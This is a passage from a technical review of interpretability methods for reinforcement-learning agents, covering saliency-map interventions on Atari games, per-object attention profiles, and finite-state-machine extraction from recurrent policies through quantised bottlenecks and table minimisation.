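Some of the claims are hard to test, such as that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, or that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its goal. The tested claims were more concrete. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet beside it, and the agent left the pellet uneaten. They also turned a formation of Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. Another team suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and found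 that it usually suffocated.

The 7% is a share of claims, not papers. Two papers supplied more than half of the 46 claims, with 17 from one and 8 from Greydanus and colleagues. The three tested claims came from two of the 11 papers.

### A claim that an experiment can refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every explanation in a fixed form:

> {concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

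In the Breakout tunnel example, the claim is that the bricks are salient (X), so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel (R) and moves the paddle to hit the ball there (B). The step from the salient bricks to this explanation is a conjecture, not a logical implication, since bricks could be salient for many reasons. Writing the claim this way suggests an experiment, because an agent that recognises tunnels should also recognise one somewhere else.

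Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that an experimenter can make:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Moving the player to a new position |

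Most saliency methods, including the blur, distort the image, whereas a semantics-preserving intervention changes the game itself, which then renders a new image. In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that also changes something else that matters. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving the tunnel preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but not "the tunnel is close to the ball".

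The researchers made these edits in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets users set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The agents had no recurrent memory. The researchers then made Jacobian, blur and object saliency maps of the same edited states.

### Moving the tunnel

Greydanus and colleagues interpreted the sudden salience of a stretch of wall in Breakout as a "tunneling mode". Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map, then shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer when they shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the bricks alone, and finally the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency pattern did not follow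 the tunnel in any of these tests.

They conclude that the tunnel's salience depends heavily on its location, so the idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels "does not hold for all possible tunnels". This conclusion is well supported for their agent, but the experiment tests only part of the claim in the template. They measured saliency after moving the tunnel but did not report where the agent then hit the ball, so they did not test behaviour B.

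### Must the map move with the wall?

The argument assumes that a learned policy should treat equivalent scenes alike. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, show what has to be true for a test like this to count against a saliency map. If a network's output $f$ stays the same when a transformation $m$, such as mirroring, is applied to the input $x$, then a faithful map $e$ should undergo the same transformation as the input:

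$$f(mx) = f(x) \;\text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e(mx) = m\,e(x)$$

The condition that the tunnel be on the left is a property of the network that the rules of Breakout don't guarantee. An agent that always digs on the left rarely sees a tunnel on the right, so training doesn't reward it for knowing what to do there.

Suppose a gap at the left end of the wall raises a critic's value estimate by 3, and gaps elsewhere have no effect. Blurring the left gap gives a saliency score of $\tfrac12 \cdot 3^2 = 4.5$. Mirroring the image moves the gap to the right, where blurring it gives a score of 0. Both scores are correct, and the map fails to mirror because the network treats left and right differently.

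For the blur method, one can go further. In a policy that plays both sides alike, mirroring the screen swaps the scores for "left" and "right" and changes nothing else. Blurring the mirrored spot in the mirrored frame gives the mirror image of the original blurred frame, so the action scores change by the same amounts, only with two of them swapped. The blur formula adds up squared changes, which come to the same total in any order:

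$$S_\pi(mx, m(i,j)) = S_\pi(x, i, j)$$

A symmetric policy would therefore always have a symmetric blur map, apart from small effects of the sampling grid. The chain rule gives the same result for plain gradients of a symmetric value estimate. So when the scene is fully mirrored but the blur map isn't, the most likely explanation is that the network isn't symmetric, though the on-screen score, which does not mirror, could also contribute. The experiment is evidence against the general claim about tunnels, but it is not evidence that the map was unfaithful.

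Shifting only the bricks is a weaker test than mirroring everything, because the shift changes the distance from the ball to the tunnel and so could change even a perfect player's estimates.

Other saliency methods can fail even when the network responds identically to an image and a transformed version of it. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a classifier that gives a picture of a T-shirt and its transformed version exactly the same probability, while the map from Gradient SHAP, a method that relies on baseline images, changes. To tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a failure, a researcher can compare the network's outputs for the original and mirrored scenes before looking at any map. Atrey and colleagues do not report this comparison.

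A strategy tied to particular positions would fit later findings on Atari agents. Blüml and colleagues edited the games' memory to create variations that should be no harder for a person, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway. In a study with more than 120 people, human scores improved on 13 of 15 modified games. Agents trained with IMPALA, the deep learning method that held up best, lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the 15. The training included sticky actions, so removing determinism from a game is not enough to make an agent flexible.

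### The score display in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might use the score to look up its next move, which would work in a deterministic game. They changed the display in four ways:

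- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and making it count down

All four changes reduced the agent's reward in the first 1,000 steps by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score display followed nearly the same curve as in the unaltered game. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the resets. Even at the highest correlation, the change in saliency accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance in the change in reward.

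The paper's text describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but its table lists three of the four as highly significant. This error does not change the finding that saliency barely tracks performance. Significance means little here because neighbouring time steps are not independent. The calculation also sets saliency to zero and freezes the reward after an agent dies, which changes both quantities together and could by itself produce a weak correlation.

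Changing the displayed score affected play, so the map correctly showed that the agent relied on the display. But saliency measures what happens when the display is hidden, and it need not change much when the display contains a different number. The map could not show whether the agent used the score as a lookup key, which justifies the paper's warning that very different behaviour can accompany almost the same map.

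The experiment doesn't establish the lookup explanation either. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes states that an agent could reach but normally doesn't from states that are unreachable in the game. A score that counts down from 3,000 is unreachable. An agent might play badly because it can no longer use the score to find its place in a memorised route, or because the strange digits disturb the network in some other way. When shown the score from an earlier point in the route, an agent using a lookup should mistakenly make the move that belonged to that point.

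### Enemies near and far

While watching their Amidar agent, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They measured distance and saliency for five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are brighter, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.01 or less:

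| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur saliency, observed | Blur saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030. The paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, which fits −0.030 in a sample of 1,000 frames, while −0.298 would have a far smaller p-value.)

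Atrey and colleagues say that there is no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and that the other saliency methods give the same result. This is roughly true of object saliency, except for enemy 4. It is not true of the blur maps, where each of the five enemies was brighter when it was closer, so the researchers' impression from watching the maps had some basis.

The correlations mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, as one would expect if something else, such as the player's position on the board, affected both distance and saliency. The published p-values imply only about 110 to 160 observations for enemies 2 to 5, enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 but too few to detect one of 0.15 reliably. The small effect for enemy 1 in the blur maps, which had a larger sample, might therefore be real. Any influence of distance on saliency is weak, but the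 data do not rule it out.

Weak dependence on distance also doesn't mean that the agent ignores nearby enemies, because an agent that tracks all five enemies wherever they are would produce the same result. Here too, a test of behaviour would have to measure how the agent moves when an enemy approaches.

### Editing the game of an agent with memory

Atrey and colleagues expect parts of their method to work on recurrent agents, but warn that repeated interventions would not work because such agents can memorise. If the experimenter changes the Amidar score every few steps, a recurrent agent's hidden state at step 500 contains traces of dozens of earlier changes. The agent's next action then reflects all these changes, so the experimenter cannot attribute it to the latest one.

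Even a single edit makes a recurrent agent's response hard to interpret. If the ball in Breakout jumps from right to left, a network with four stacked frames has a consistent picture again once all four frames come from after the jump, or immediately if the experimenter edits all four. A recurrent network receives the new frame along with a memory of the ball on the right, so an unusual response could come from the new position or from the conflict between the frame and the memory. Mirroring the game from its first frame avoids this conflict because the agent builds up its memory in the mirrored world, but it tests the whole policy and no longer isolates a single decision. For their recurrent agents, Danesh and colleagues used "functional pruning" to test an extracted machine instead of editing the game.

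### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues cite the 7% figure and try to replace the inspection of selected frames with measurement. They compute an "attention profile", which gives the share of saliency on each object, averaged over a set of frames. With layer-wise relevance propagation, they first find how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributed to the output, and keep the smallest set of neurons $S$ that accounts for 90% of the total. They then trace each of these neurons back to the pixels and add up the relevance within each object $o$:

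$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of frames, $R_k$ the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, $P_o$ the pixels of the object, and $R_p^{(k)}$ the relevance of pixel $p$ to neuron $k$. If two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives 50% of the first neuron's relevance and 25% of the second's, the ball's share is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

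The researchers used 50 frames in which every object is visible and none overlap. For Atari, the frames came from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents, so agents trained with other algorithms might rarely reach such positions. In Breakout, they also computed profiles on new frames at each measurement and found the same overall development, though the size of some changes differed.

Beylier and colleagues repeat the measurement during training to get a curve for each object. They then compare agents trained under different conditions and use behavioural tests to check what they infer from the curves.

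### Four algorithms on four Atari games

The comparison covered ten agents for each combination of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN) and four games. In Breakout, saliency at first shifted in the same way for all the algorithms, from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had improved noticeably. It later returned to the bricks only in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which is why they failed when the researchers recoloured the wall.

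By the end of training, the profiles differed by algorithm in every game. Beylier and colleagues measured the separation with a statistic that is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than other agents, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. The statistic was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings.

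They suspected that the cause was DQN's training on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which could repeatedly expose the network to rare but informative arrangements of bricks. To test this, they trained new agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 steps. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers were also less vulnerable to recoloured bricks, but buffer size had a weaker effect on QR-DQN's robustness.

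Because this experiment changes the training, it supports the causal claim that a larger buffer makes an agent rely more on the bricks, though there were only three agents per setting. The network might recognise particular arrangements of bricks, count the remaining bricks to estimate future reward, or use them to judge how far a familiar game has progressed. Recolouring the wall would disrupt all three uses. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, recolouring is also a distortion, because it changes the bricks' colours but not their positions.

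### Two balls in Pong

To study the effect of rewards, Beylier and colleagues built their own Pong with up to two balls. The first ball always counts as in the normal game. In the "Distractor" version, the second ball earns the agent nothing. In the "Dual" version, the agent gains a point whenever it hits the second ball and loses one whenever it misses.

The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version. Distractor agents had more saliency on the first ball and Dual agents on the second, and the separation between the two groups was 0.97. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Distractor agents also sometimes went for the worthless ball, in keeping with its remaining share of saliency.

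This is a much better test than watching videos, because the profile predicts a choice that the agent's behavior can contradict. However, the second ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in the Distractor version but passes through it in the Dual version. This difference in movement weakens the conclusion that the reward alone made the difference.

Beylier and colleagues swapped the balls' colours and found the same preferences. But the agents receive the game in greyscale. With the usual conversion, the white ball has a brightness of 236 and the yellow one 226 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the swap hardly changed the network's input. The result is therefore weak evidence for their interpretation that the agents had learned which ball mattered and were not responding to its appearance. The similar brightness might also explain why Distractor agents never stopped chasing the worthless ball.

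The opponent's paddle could help the agents tell the balls apart, because the game program moves it to the height of the first ball. During training, saliency rose on this paddle before it rose on the agent's own. That fits the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in Atari Pong. Hiding the opponent would test whether these agents use it too, but Beylier and colleagues report no such experiment.

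*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated driving, too, the reward can change how attention relates to risk. In several scenarios, the two were positively correlated under one reward design and negatively correlated under another.

### Redundant senses in a simulated arm

Beylier and colleagues' other agents control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. They receive images and proprioception, the body's sense of its own joints and movements. In one task, a display shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. In another, the agent uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car.

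The parking agents ended up relying more on vision, and the button agents more on proprioception. Beylier and colleagues suspected that, because the buttons never moved, the button agents had learned where they were and could reach them using proprioception. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. These agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed buttons ($p = 0.009$). Plain gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but that test was inconclusive.

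The agents with moving buttons also learned the task much less well, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the difference in saliency could partly reflect how far each group had progressed. More importantly, the comparison shows that a different environment produces a different saliency profile, but it is weaker evidence of how the original agents worked. A direct test would be to move the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones. If it reached for the old position, it was relying on a memorised movement. Beylier and colleagues do not report this test.

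### From reliance to representation

Beylier and colleagues answer much of the complaint about subjectivity. Their profiles use many frames and agents, and in Breakout and Pong the agents' behaviour could have proved their interpretation wrong. Most of the patterns also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) and a blur method.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a bias. Doubling the ball's size in the custom Pong increased its share of saliency before the agent had learned anything. This bias affects comparisons between the ball and the paddle within one profile, but not comparisons between agents on the same frames. The alternative methods also put over 60% of their saliency on the game's background, whereas relevance propagation concentrated on the objects. Beylier and colleagues computed the alternative methods'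 maps from the whole last hidden layer. In A2C and PPO, that layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so an object's share of saliency may reflect the estimated value rather than the choice of action.

In Atrey and colleagues' template, these experiments connect a salient concept X to a behaviour B but leave the representation R mostly to conjecture. For instance, the size of the replay buffer affects both the saliency of the bricks and the agent's vulnerability to recolouring, so the two can rise together whatever the network has learned about bricks. Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that a profile needs objects named in advance and can miss relations such as distance and speed. The Pong shortcut is such a relation, between the heights of the two paddles, and a profile would only assign a separate share of saliency to each paddle. None of the agents they studied was recurrent, and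 a profile has no entry for an object that has left the screen, even if the agent remembers it.

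## How is a finite-state machine extracted by quantising an agent's memory?

Quantised bottleneck insertion, a method from Koul and colleagues, extracts a finite-state machine from an agent's memory, which saliency maps of the current frame leave out. It passes a trained network's memory vector and features through inserted layers whose units can take only three values. The network then runs on a finite set of codes, so its behaviour can be written as a table of states and transitions.

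Koul and colleagues suspect that a continuous memory vector often stores a few discrete facts, such as which phase of a task the agent is in, and that a coarse code could expose them. They don't expect every recurrent policy to have a compact code. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record the features $f_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$ at every step.
2. Train one quantised bottleneck network to reproduce the features and another to reproduce the hidden states.
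3. Insert both into the agent, so that features and memory pass through them.
4. If the agent now does worse, fine-tune it to match the original agent's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified agent and enter every transition in a table.
6. Minimise the table by merging states and observation symbols.

Training a network with three-valued memory from scratch would make the first four steps unnecessary, but Koul and colleagues could not get such networks to play Atari games well. Instead, an ordinary recurrent network learns the task first. The bottlenecks then only have to copy vectors, which doesn't require learning how events unfold over time.

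The recordings in step 1 need variety, so for Atari the researchers let the agent play normally for a random number of steps, then made it act at random 30% of the time.

### Rounding to three values

A quantised bottleneck network is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder $E$ turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers between −1 and 1, a quantiser rounds each number to −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the input from the rounded list:

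$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

For example, if the encoder outputs (0.2, −0.9, 0.7), the code is (0, −1, 1). The Atari agents' 32-number hidden states pass through a bottleneck of 64 or 128 three-valued units, so the loss of detail comes from the rounding rather than from a narrow layer.

The encoder needs an activation function that keeps its outputs between −1 and 1. The usual choice would be tanh, an S-shaped curve, but its slope is close to 1 near zero. Small corrections during training therefore easily push a unit away from zero, which makes the middle value hard to learn. Koul and colleagues use a curve that is flat in the middle:

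$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

This function's slope is exactly 0 at $x = 0$. At $x = 0.1$ the slope is about 0.11, compared with 0.99 for tanh, so the same training signal moves $x$ only about a ninth as far. Inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 round to the middle value, 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

A second difficulty is that rounding would leave the encoder with no training signal. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error responds to a tiny change in that weight, but rounding usually removes the effect of such a change. For example, 0.30 and 0.31 both round to 0. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

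The standard solution is the straight-through estimator, which, as Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini (2022), in *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants*, explain, uses one function to compute the output and a different one to compute the gradient. Koul and colleagues round on the forward pass and pretend on the backward pass that the derivative of rounding is 1. If $q$ is the rounded value of $\phi(x)$ and $L$ is the reconstruction error, the encoder receives

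$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\cdot 1 \cdot \phi'(x)$$

Suppose $x = 0.5$, so that $\phi(x) \approx 0.24$ and $q = 0$, and that a larger $q$ would improve the decoder's output. The true derivative is zero, but updates based on the estimate increase $x$ until $\phi(x)$ passes 0.5 and $q$ becomes 1. Hudák and colleagues list the resulting bias as a weakness of the design, though Koul and colleagues found the estimator quite effective in practice.

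### How many states a code allows

A layer of $B$ three-valued units has $3^B$ possible codes, which is 81 for 4 units, 6,561 for 8, and about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ for the 64 units in the smallest Atari bottleneck. But only codes that occur while the agent runs become states of the machine, and a Pong agent with 64 units produced fewer than 400.

Hudák and colleagues later objected to the exponential growth in memory nodes, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that methods which discretise the memory work only for small networks. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) limits the number of nodes by adapting the same bottleneck with only three units, which allow at most 27 memory nodes.

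The objection is strongest for a method that has to enumerate every possible code. A machine built from visited codes can't have many more states than there were recorded steps, however large $B$ is, but it covers only the situations that came up during recording.

### Why insertion produces a finite-state machine

Koul and colleagues insert the feature bottleneck between the feature extractor and the recurrent layer, and the memory bottleneck in the loop that carries the memory to the next step. Let $u_t$ be the code of the features and $c_t$ the code of the memory. If $D_f$ and $D_h$ are the two decoders and $E_h$ is the memory encoder, the next memory code is

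$$c_{t+1} = \text{quantize}\Big(E_h\big(\delta(D_f(u_t),\, D_h(c_t))\big)\Big)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the two codes, so the same pair $(c_t, u_t)$ always leads to the same next code, as a Moore machine's transition function requires. The policy also depends only on the discrete memory, so each state has one action. Because the updates are deterministic, the design cannot represent a controller that moves between memory states at random, another limitation that Hudák and colleagues point out.

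Earlier extraction methods, such as clustering memory vectors, produced a machine separate from the network. Quantising the memory puts the discrete parts inside the network, and ordinary training can recover the performance lost by adding them.

The bottlenecks will probably do some damage because neither copies its input perfectly. Rounding removes small errors, since all hidden states with the same code become identical after decoding. But an error that moves one unit from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the code, and the network then continues from a different memory.

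The reconstruction error also does not depend on which numbers in the memory affect the action. The researchers' code partly compensates for this. According to its documentation, reproduced by ecosyste.ms in *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, the code inserts the memory bottleneck into the agent after every round of training, tests the agent on the task, and keeps the bottleneck that performs best.

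Fine-tuning then uses the original agent's recorded runs. If the original agent gave two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the modified network learns to reproduce both numbers. Koul and colleagues found this much more stable than training the network only to choose the same action. In one setting of a synthetic counting task, fine-tuning raised the score from 78% to 100%.

The extracted machine describes the fine-tuned network, not the original. Koul and colleagues compare the two by their scores. Equal scores are good evidence that the modified agent is as capable as the original, but weaker evidence that both would choose the same action in every situation.

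### A table with gaps

To build the machine, the researchers run the modified agent and record each transition in these codes, together with the action. If $p$ different memory codes and $q$ different feature codes occur, the transition table has $p$ rows and $q$ columns. Each cell holds the next state when the agent is in that row's state and receives that column's observation.

Most cells in a large transition table stay empty. One machine listed by ecosyste.ms, extracted from an agent for the simulated landing task Lunar Lander, has 1,502 states and 1,165 observation symbols. Its table has about 1.75 million cells, one for each pair of state and symbol, and each recorded step can fill at most one. Many pairs may also be impossible, since a lander about to touch down doesn't suddenly receive readings from high above the ground.

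Engineers were already using such tables in the 1960s. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*, describe a program that helped design support equipment for the computer of a Mariner spacecraft. In their example of a circuit, a blank cell represents a transition that cannot occur, so the designer can fill it with anything. In an agent's table, however, a blank cell means only that the transition did not occur in the recorded runs. It may still occur later, and the network would then respond in some definite way.

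One could fill an empty cell by putting its two codes into the formula for $c_{t+1}$. Hudák and colleagues fill every cell in a similar way, by querying a network that they train to imitate the agent. For Koul and colleagues' agents, querying 1.75 million cells would take only one step of a small network per cell. But some results would be codes not yet in the table, which would add new rows, and we would learn little about the agent from pairs that cannot occur. Koul and colleagues tabulate only the transitions they saw and pass the table to a minimisation procedure.

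### Minimisation

Two states of a complete machine are equivalent if every sequence of observations produces the same actions from both. Merging equivalent states does not change the machine's behaviour, and fast algorithms can do it. If the machine's table has gaps, the corresponding relation is compatibility. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) defines two states as compatible if they give the same outputs for every input sequence that the table specifies for both.

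Compatibility is not transitive. Suppose the agent stays still in three states P, Q and R. Observation $x$ leads to moving up in P and to moving down in R, and the table has no entry for $x$ in Q. If the table contains no other conflicts, Q is compatible with both P and R, but P and R are incompatible. Merging Q with P gives a machine that moves up when it observes $x$ in Q, while merging Q with R gives one that moves down. Both machines are the same size and consistent with the record.

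Koul and colleagues minimise their tables with the technique of Paull and Unger (1959). Ebersole and Lecoq describe it in three stages:

1. Find the compatible pairs. Rule out all pairs with conflicting outputs, then all pairs that lead under the same input to a pair already ruled out, and repeat until nothing changes.
2. Combine the pairs into the largest possible sets in which all states are compatible with one another. If 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5 are compatible pairs, then 3, 4 and 5 form a compatible set.
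3. Choose sets, or parts of sets, to serve as the states of the smaller machine.

The sets chosen in the third stage must meet two conditions, which Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) call cover and closure in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*. Cover requires every original state to belong to at least one chosen set. Closure requires that, for each chosen set and each observation, all the recorded next states lie together in one chosen set, because otherwise the new machine would have no single next state. The chosen sets may overlap, so one original state can end up in two states of the smaller machine.

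Renkin and colleagues note that finding the smallest choice is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Paull and Unger called the problem "extremely complex" and tried their techniques on about two dozen tables with up to about 15 rows, none of which took more than two hours. Ebersole and Lecoq left the trial-and-error decisions to the user, who typed them in while the program ran. The tables of recurrent agents can have thousands of rows, so a machine described as minimal may not be the smallest possible.

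Koul and colleagues call the minimised machine "equivalent" to the original, but "compatible" is more exact when the table has gaps. The smaller machine reproduces everything in the record, while the minimisation procedure may fill the blank cells in any way.

The method also merges observation symbols that cause the same transition from every state, which standard minimisation does not do. This makes the diagram much easier to read. The number of remaining symbols is also informative, because a machine with only one is open-loop.

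### One record, two explanations

Filling gaps can change the conclusion about what an agent uses its memory for. Suppose an agent always starts in state 1 and plays an identical episode every time, with a different observation at each step:

| State | Action | Recorded observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | b | 2 |
| 2 | up | c | 3 |
| 3 | down | d | 4 |
| 4 | stay | e | 5 |
| 5 | up | f | 6 |
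| 6 | down | none, episode ends | none |

The full table has six rows and five columns, and only five of its 30 cells are filled. No two states share a recorded observation, so any two states with the same action are compatible. Minimisation can therefore merge the six states into three, here called Wait (1 and 4), Rise (2 and 5) and Fall (3 and 6). Ten of the 15 cells in the smaller table are still blank.

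One way to fill them is to let b and e always lead to Rise, c and f to Fall, and d to Wait. The current observation then determines the action, and the agent appears to need no memory. Another way is to let every observation move the machine from Wait to Rise, from Rise to Fall, and from Fall to Wait. All five symbols then merge into one, and the agent appears to ignore the screen.

Both machines have three states and reproduce the episode perfectly. An experiment could distinguish them by showing the agent observation c in state 1, where the memoryless machine moves down and the open-loop machine moves up. More episodes wouldn't help, since every episode would be the same.

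How the blank cells are filled can also affect performance if the machine acts in new episodes. In the results listed by ecosyste.ms, minimisation cut the Lunar Lander machine from 1,502 states to 52, and its score fell from 198 to 115. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the score fell from about −74 to −89. The simplest explanation is that the minimised machines met pairs of states and observations that weren't in the record. The score in the Atari game Chopper Command also fell, from 4,000 to 1,890, which is harder to explain if the game was deterministic, because an exact replay should never reach a blank cell.

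### Mode Counter: tasks with a known machine

To check the whole procedure on tasks whose smallest correct machine was already known, Koul and colleagues designed the Mode Counter environments. In these, a hidden "mode" changes over time, and the agent has to choose the action that matches it. There are four modes and four actions. Each observation is a number between 0 and 1. An informative observation falls in the quarter of that range assigned to the current mode, while an uninformative one can fall anywhere.

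Three versions of the task require different kinds of memory:

- In Amnesia, the mode changes at random at every step and every observation is informative, so the agent needs no memory.
- In Blind, no observation is informative. The modes follow a fixed sequence, and the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, the next mode is random and can last several steps, but only its first observation is informative. The agent has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted, so that it knows when to use an observation again.

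The researchers trained a small recurrent network with eight memory units on each task by having it imitate the known best policy, which all the networks learned perfectly. They then tried bottlenecks of four and eight units for both the memory and the observations. These are some of the results:

| Task | Memory units | Observation units | States before minimising | States after | Correct number | Accuracy after |
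|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Blind | 4 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker | 4 | 4 | 58 | 50 | 10 | 98% |
| Tracker | 4 | 8 | 23 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker | 8 | 4 | 91 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker | 8 | 8 | 85 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Koul and colleagues recovered the exact minimal machine in every setting except Tracker with four units in each bottleneck. The diagrams also correctly show how each agent uses memory. In the Amnesia machine, each observation leads to the same next state regardless of the current state. The Blind machine has only one observation symbol left, so its transitions can only count steps.

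Performance was perfect when the researchers inserted just one of the two bottlenecks, so they conclude that the failure came from the errors of the two adding up. A shortage of codes doesn't explain it, because four units allow 81 codes and the task needs only ten states.

Accuracy was 98%, but the machine had five times as many states as it needed. Minimisation preserves the agent's recorded mistakes along with its correct actions. If the agent errs only after one history, the machine needs extra states to separate that history from the others. A simple strategy with a few errors can therefore produce a large machine.

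### Tomita grammars

The second test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark for learning finite-state machines. Each grammar is a rule that accepts some strings of zeros and ones and rejects the rest. Grammar 5, for example, accepts strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. A machine needs four states for this, one for each combination of odd or even counts of zeros and ones.

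Koul and colleagues trained a network with ten memory units on each grammar, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested it on 100 more strings. The observations were already discrete, so only the memory needed a bottleneck.

| Grammar | Memory units | States before minimising | States after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| 5 | 16 | 316 | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 8 | 100 | 12 | 98% |
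| 6 | 16 | 518 | 11 | 99% |
| 7 | 8 | 25 | 5 | 100% |
| 7 | 16 | 107 | 5 | 100% |

The machines for grammars 1 to 4 and 7 were exact with both bottleneck sizes. The paper's text lists only grammar 6 as an exception, but its table shows that grammar 5 also failed with eight units. With 16 units, the machine for grammar 5 was larger at first but ended with the correct four states. A finer code can thus give a simpler machine, because it reproduces the network without adding errors.

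The two exceptions have different causes. The original network for grammar 5 classified all the test strings correctly, so the mistakes came from the bottleneck. The network for grammar 6 classified only 99% correctly. Three states are enough to check this grammar, which accepts a string if the numbers of ones and zeros differ by a multiple of three. But a machine that faithfully represents an imperfect network should reproduce its errors, so 11 or 12 states may be a reasonable description of what that network had learned.

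Even without knowing the correct machines, a researcher could have noticed a problem with Tracker and grammar 5, because accuracy was lower than the original network's in both cases. A different bottleneck size restored it.

### Why larger tasks are different

These tests are good evidence that the procedure can preserve a perfect policy and reduce it to its simplest form, but weaker evidence about how the network organises its memory. The 16-unit network for grammar 5 used 316 codes for a task that needs four states, and minimisation reduced these to four. Any other network that applied the same rule perfectly should reduce to the same four states, however it stored the information.

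The small tasks also produce unusually complete transition tables. With two input symbols, the 316 states for grammar 5 make only 632 cells, and the Tracker machine, with 91 states and five observation symbols, has 455. The inputs are also random, so many different observations can occur in the same state over many episodes. This leaves few missing transitions for minimisation to fill in. A table like Lunar Lander's has thousands of times as many cells, and some of its rows may contain only one entry.

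Long games also differ from simple tasks in how often important situations occur. A bottleneck learns to reproduce the memory vectors in its training recordings. If a simple task is run many times, the recordings can easily include every important situation. In a long game, a situation that decides the outcome may occur once in thousands of steps, so a bottleneck can have a low average error and still reproduce the memory badly at that moment.

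The tests also never combine counting with observations that repeat exactly. In Blind, the agent counts, but the observations are random noise. The same state is therefore paired with different symbols in different episodes, and it is clear from the record that the symbols make no difference. In a deterministic Atari game, the same screen can appear at the same step in every episode. The table then looks like the six-state example, where a memoryless machine and an open-loop machine fit equally well.

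## What do extracted machines show about how Atari agents use memory and the screen?

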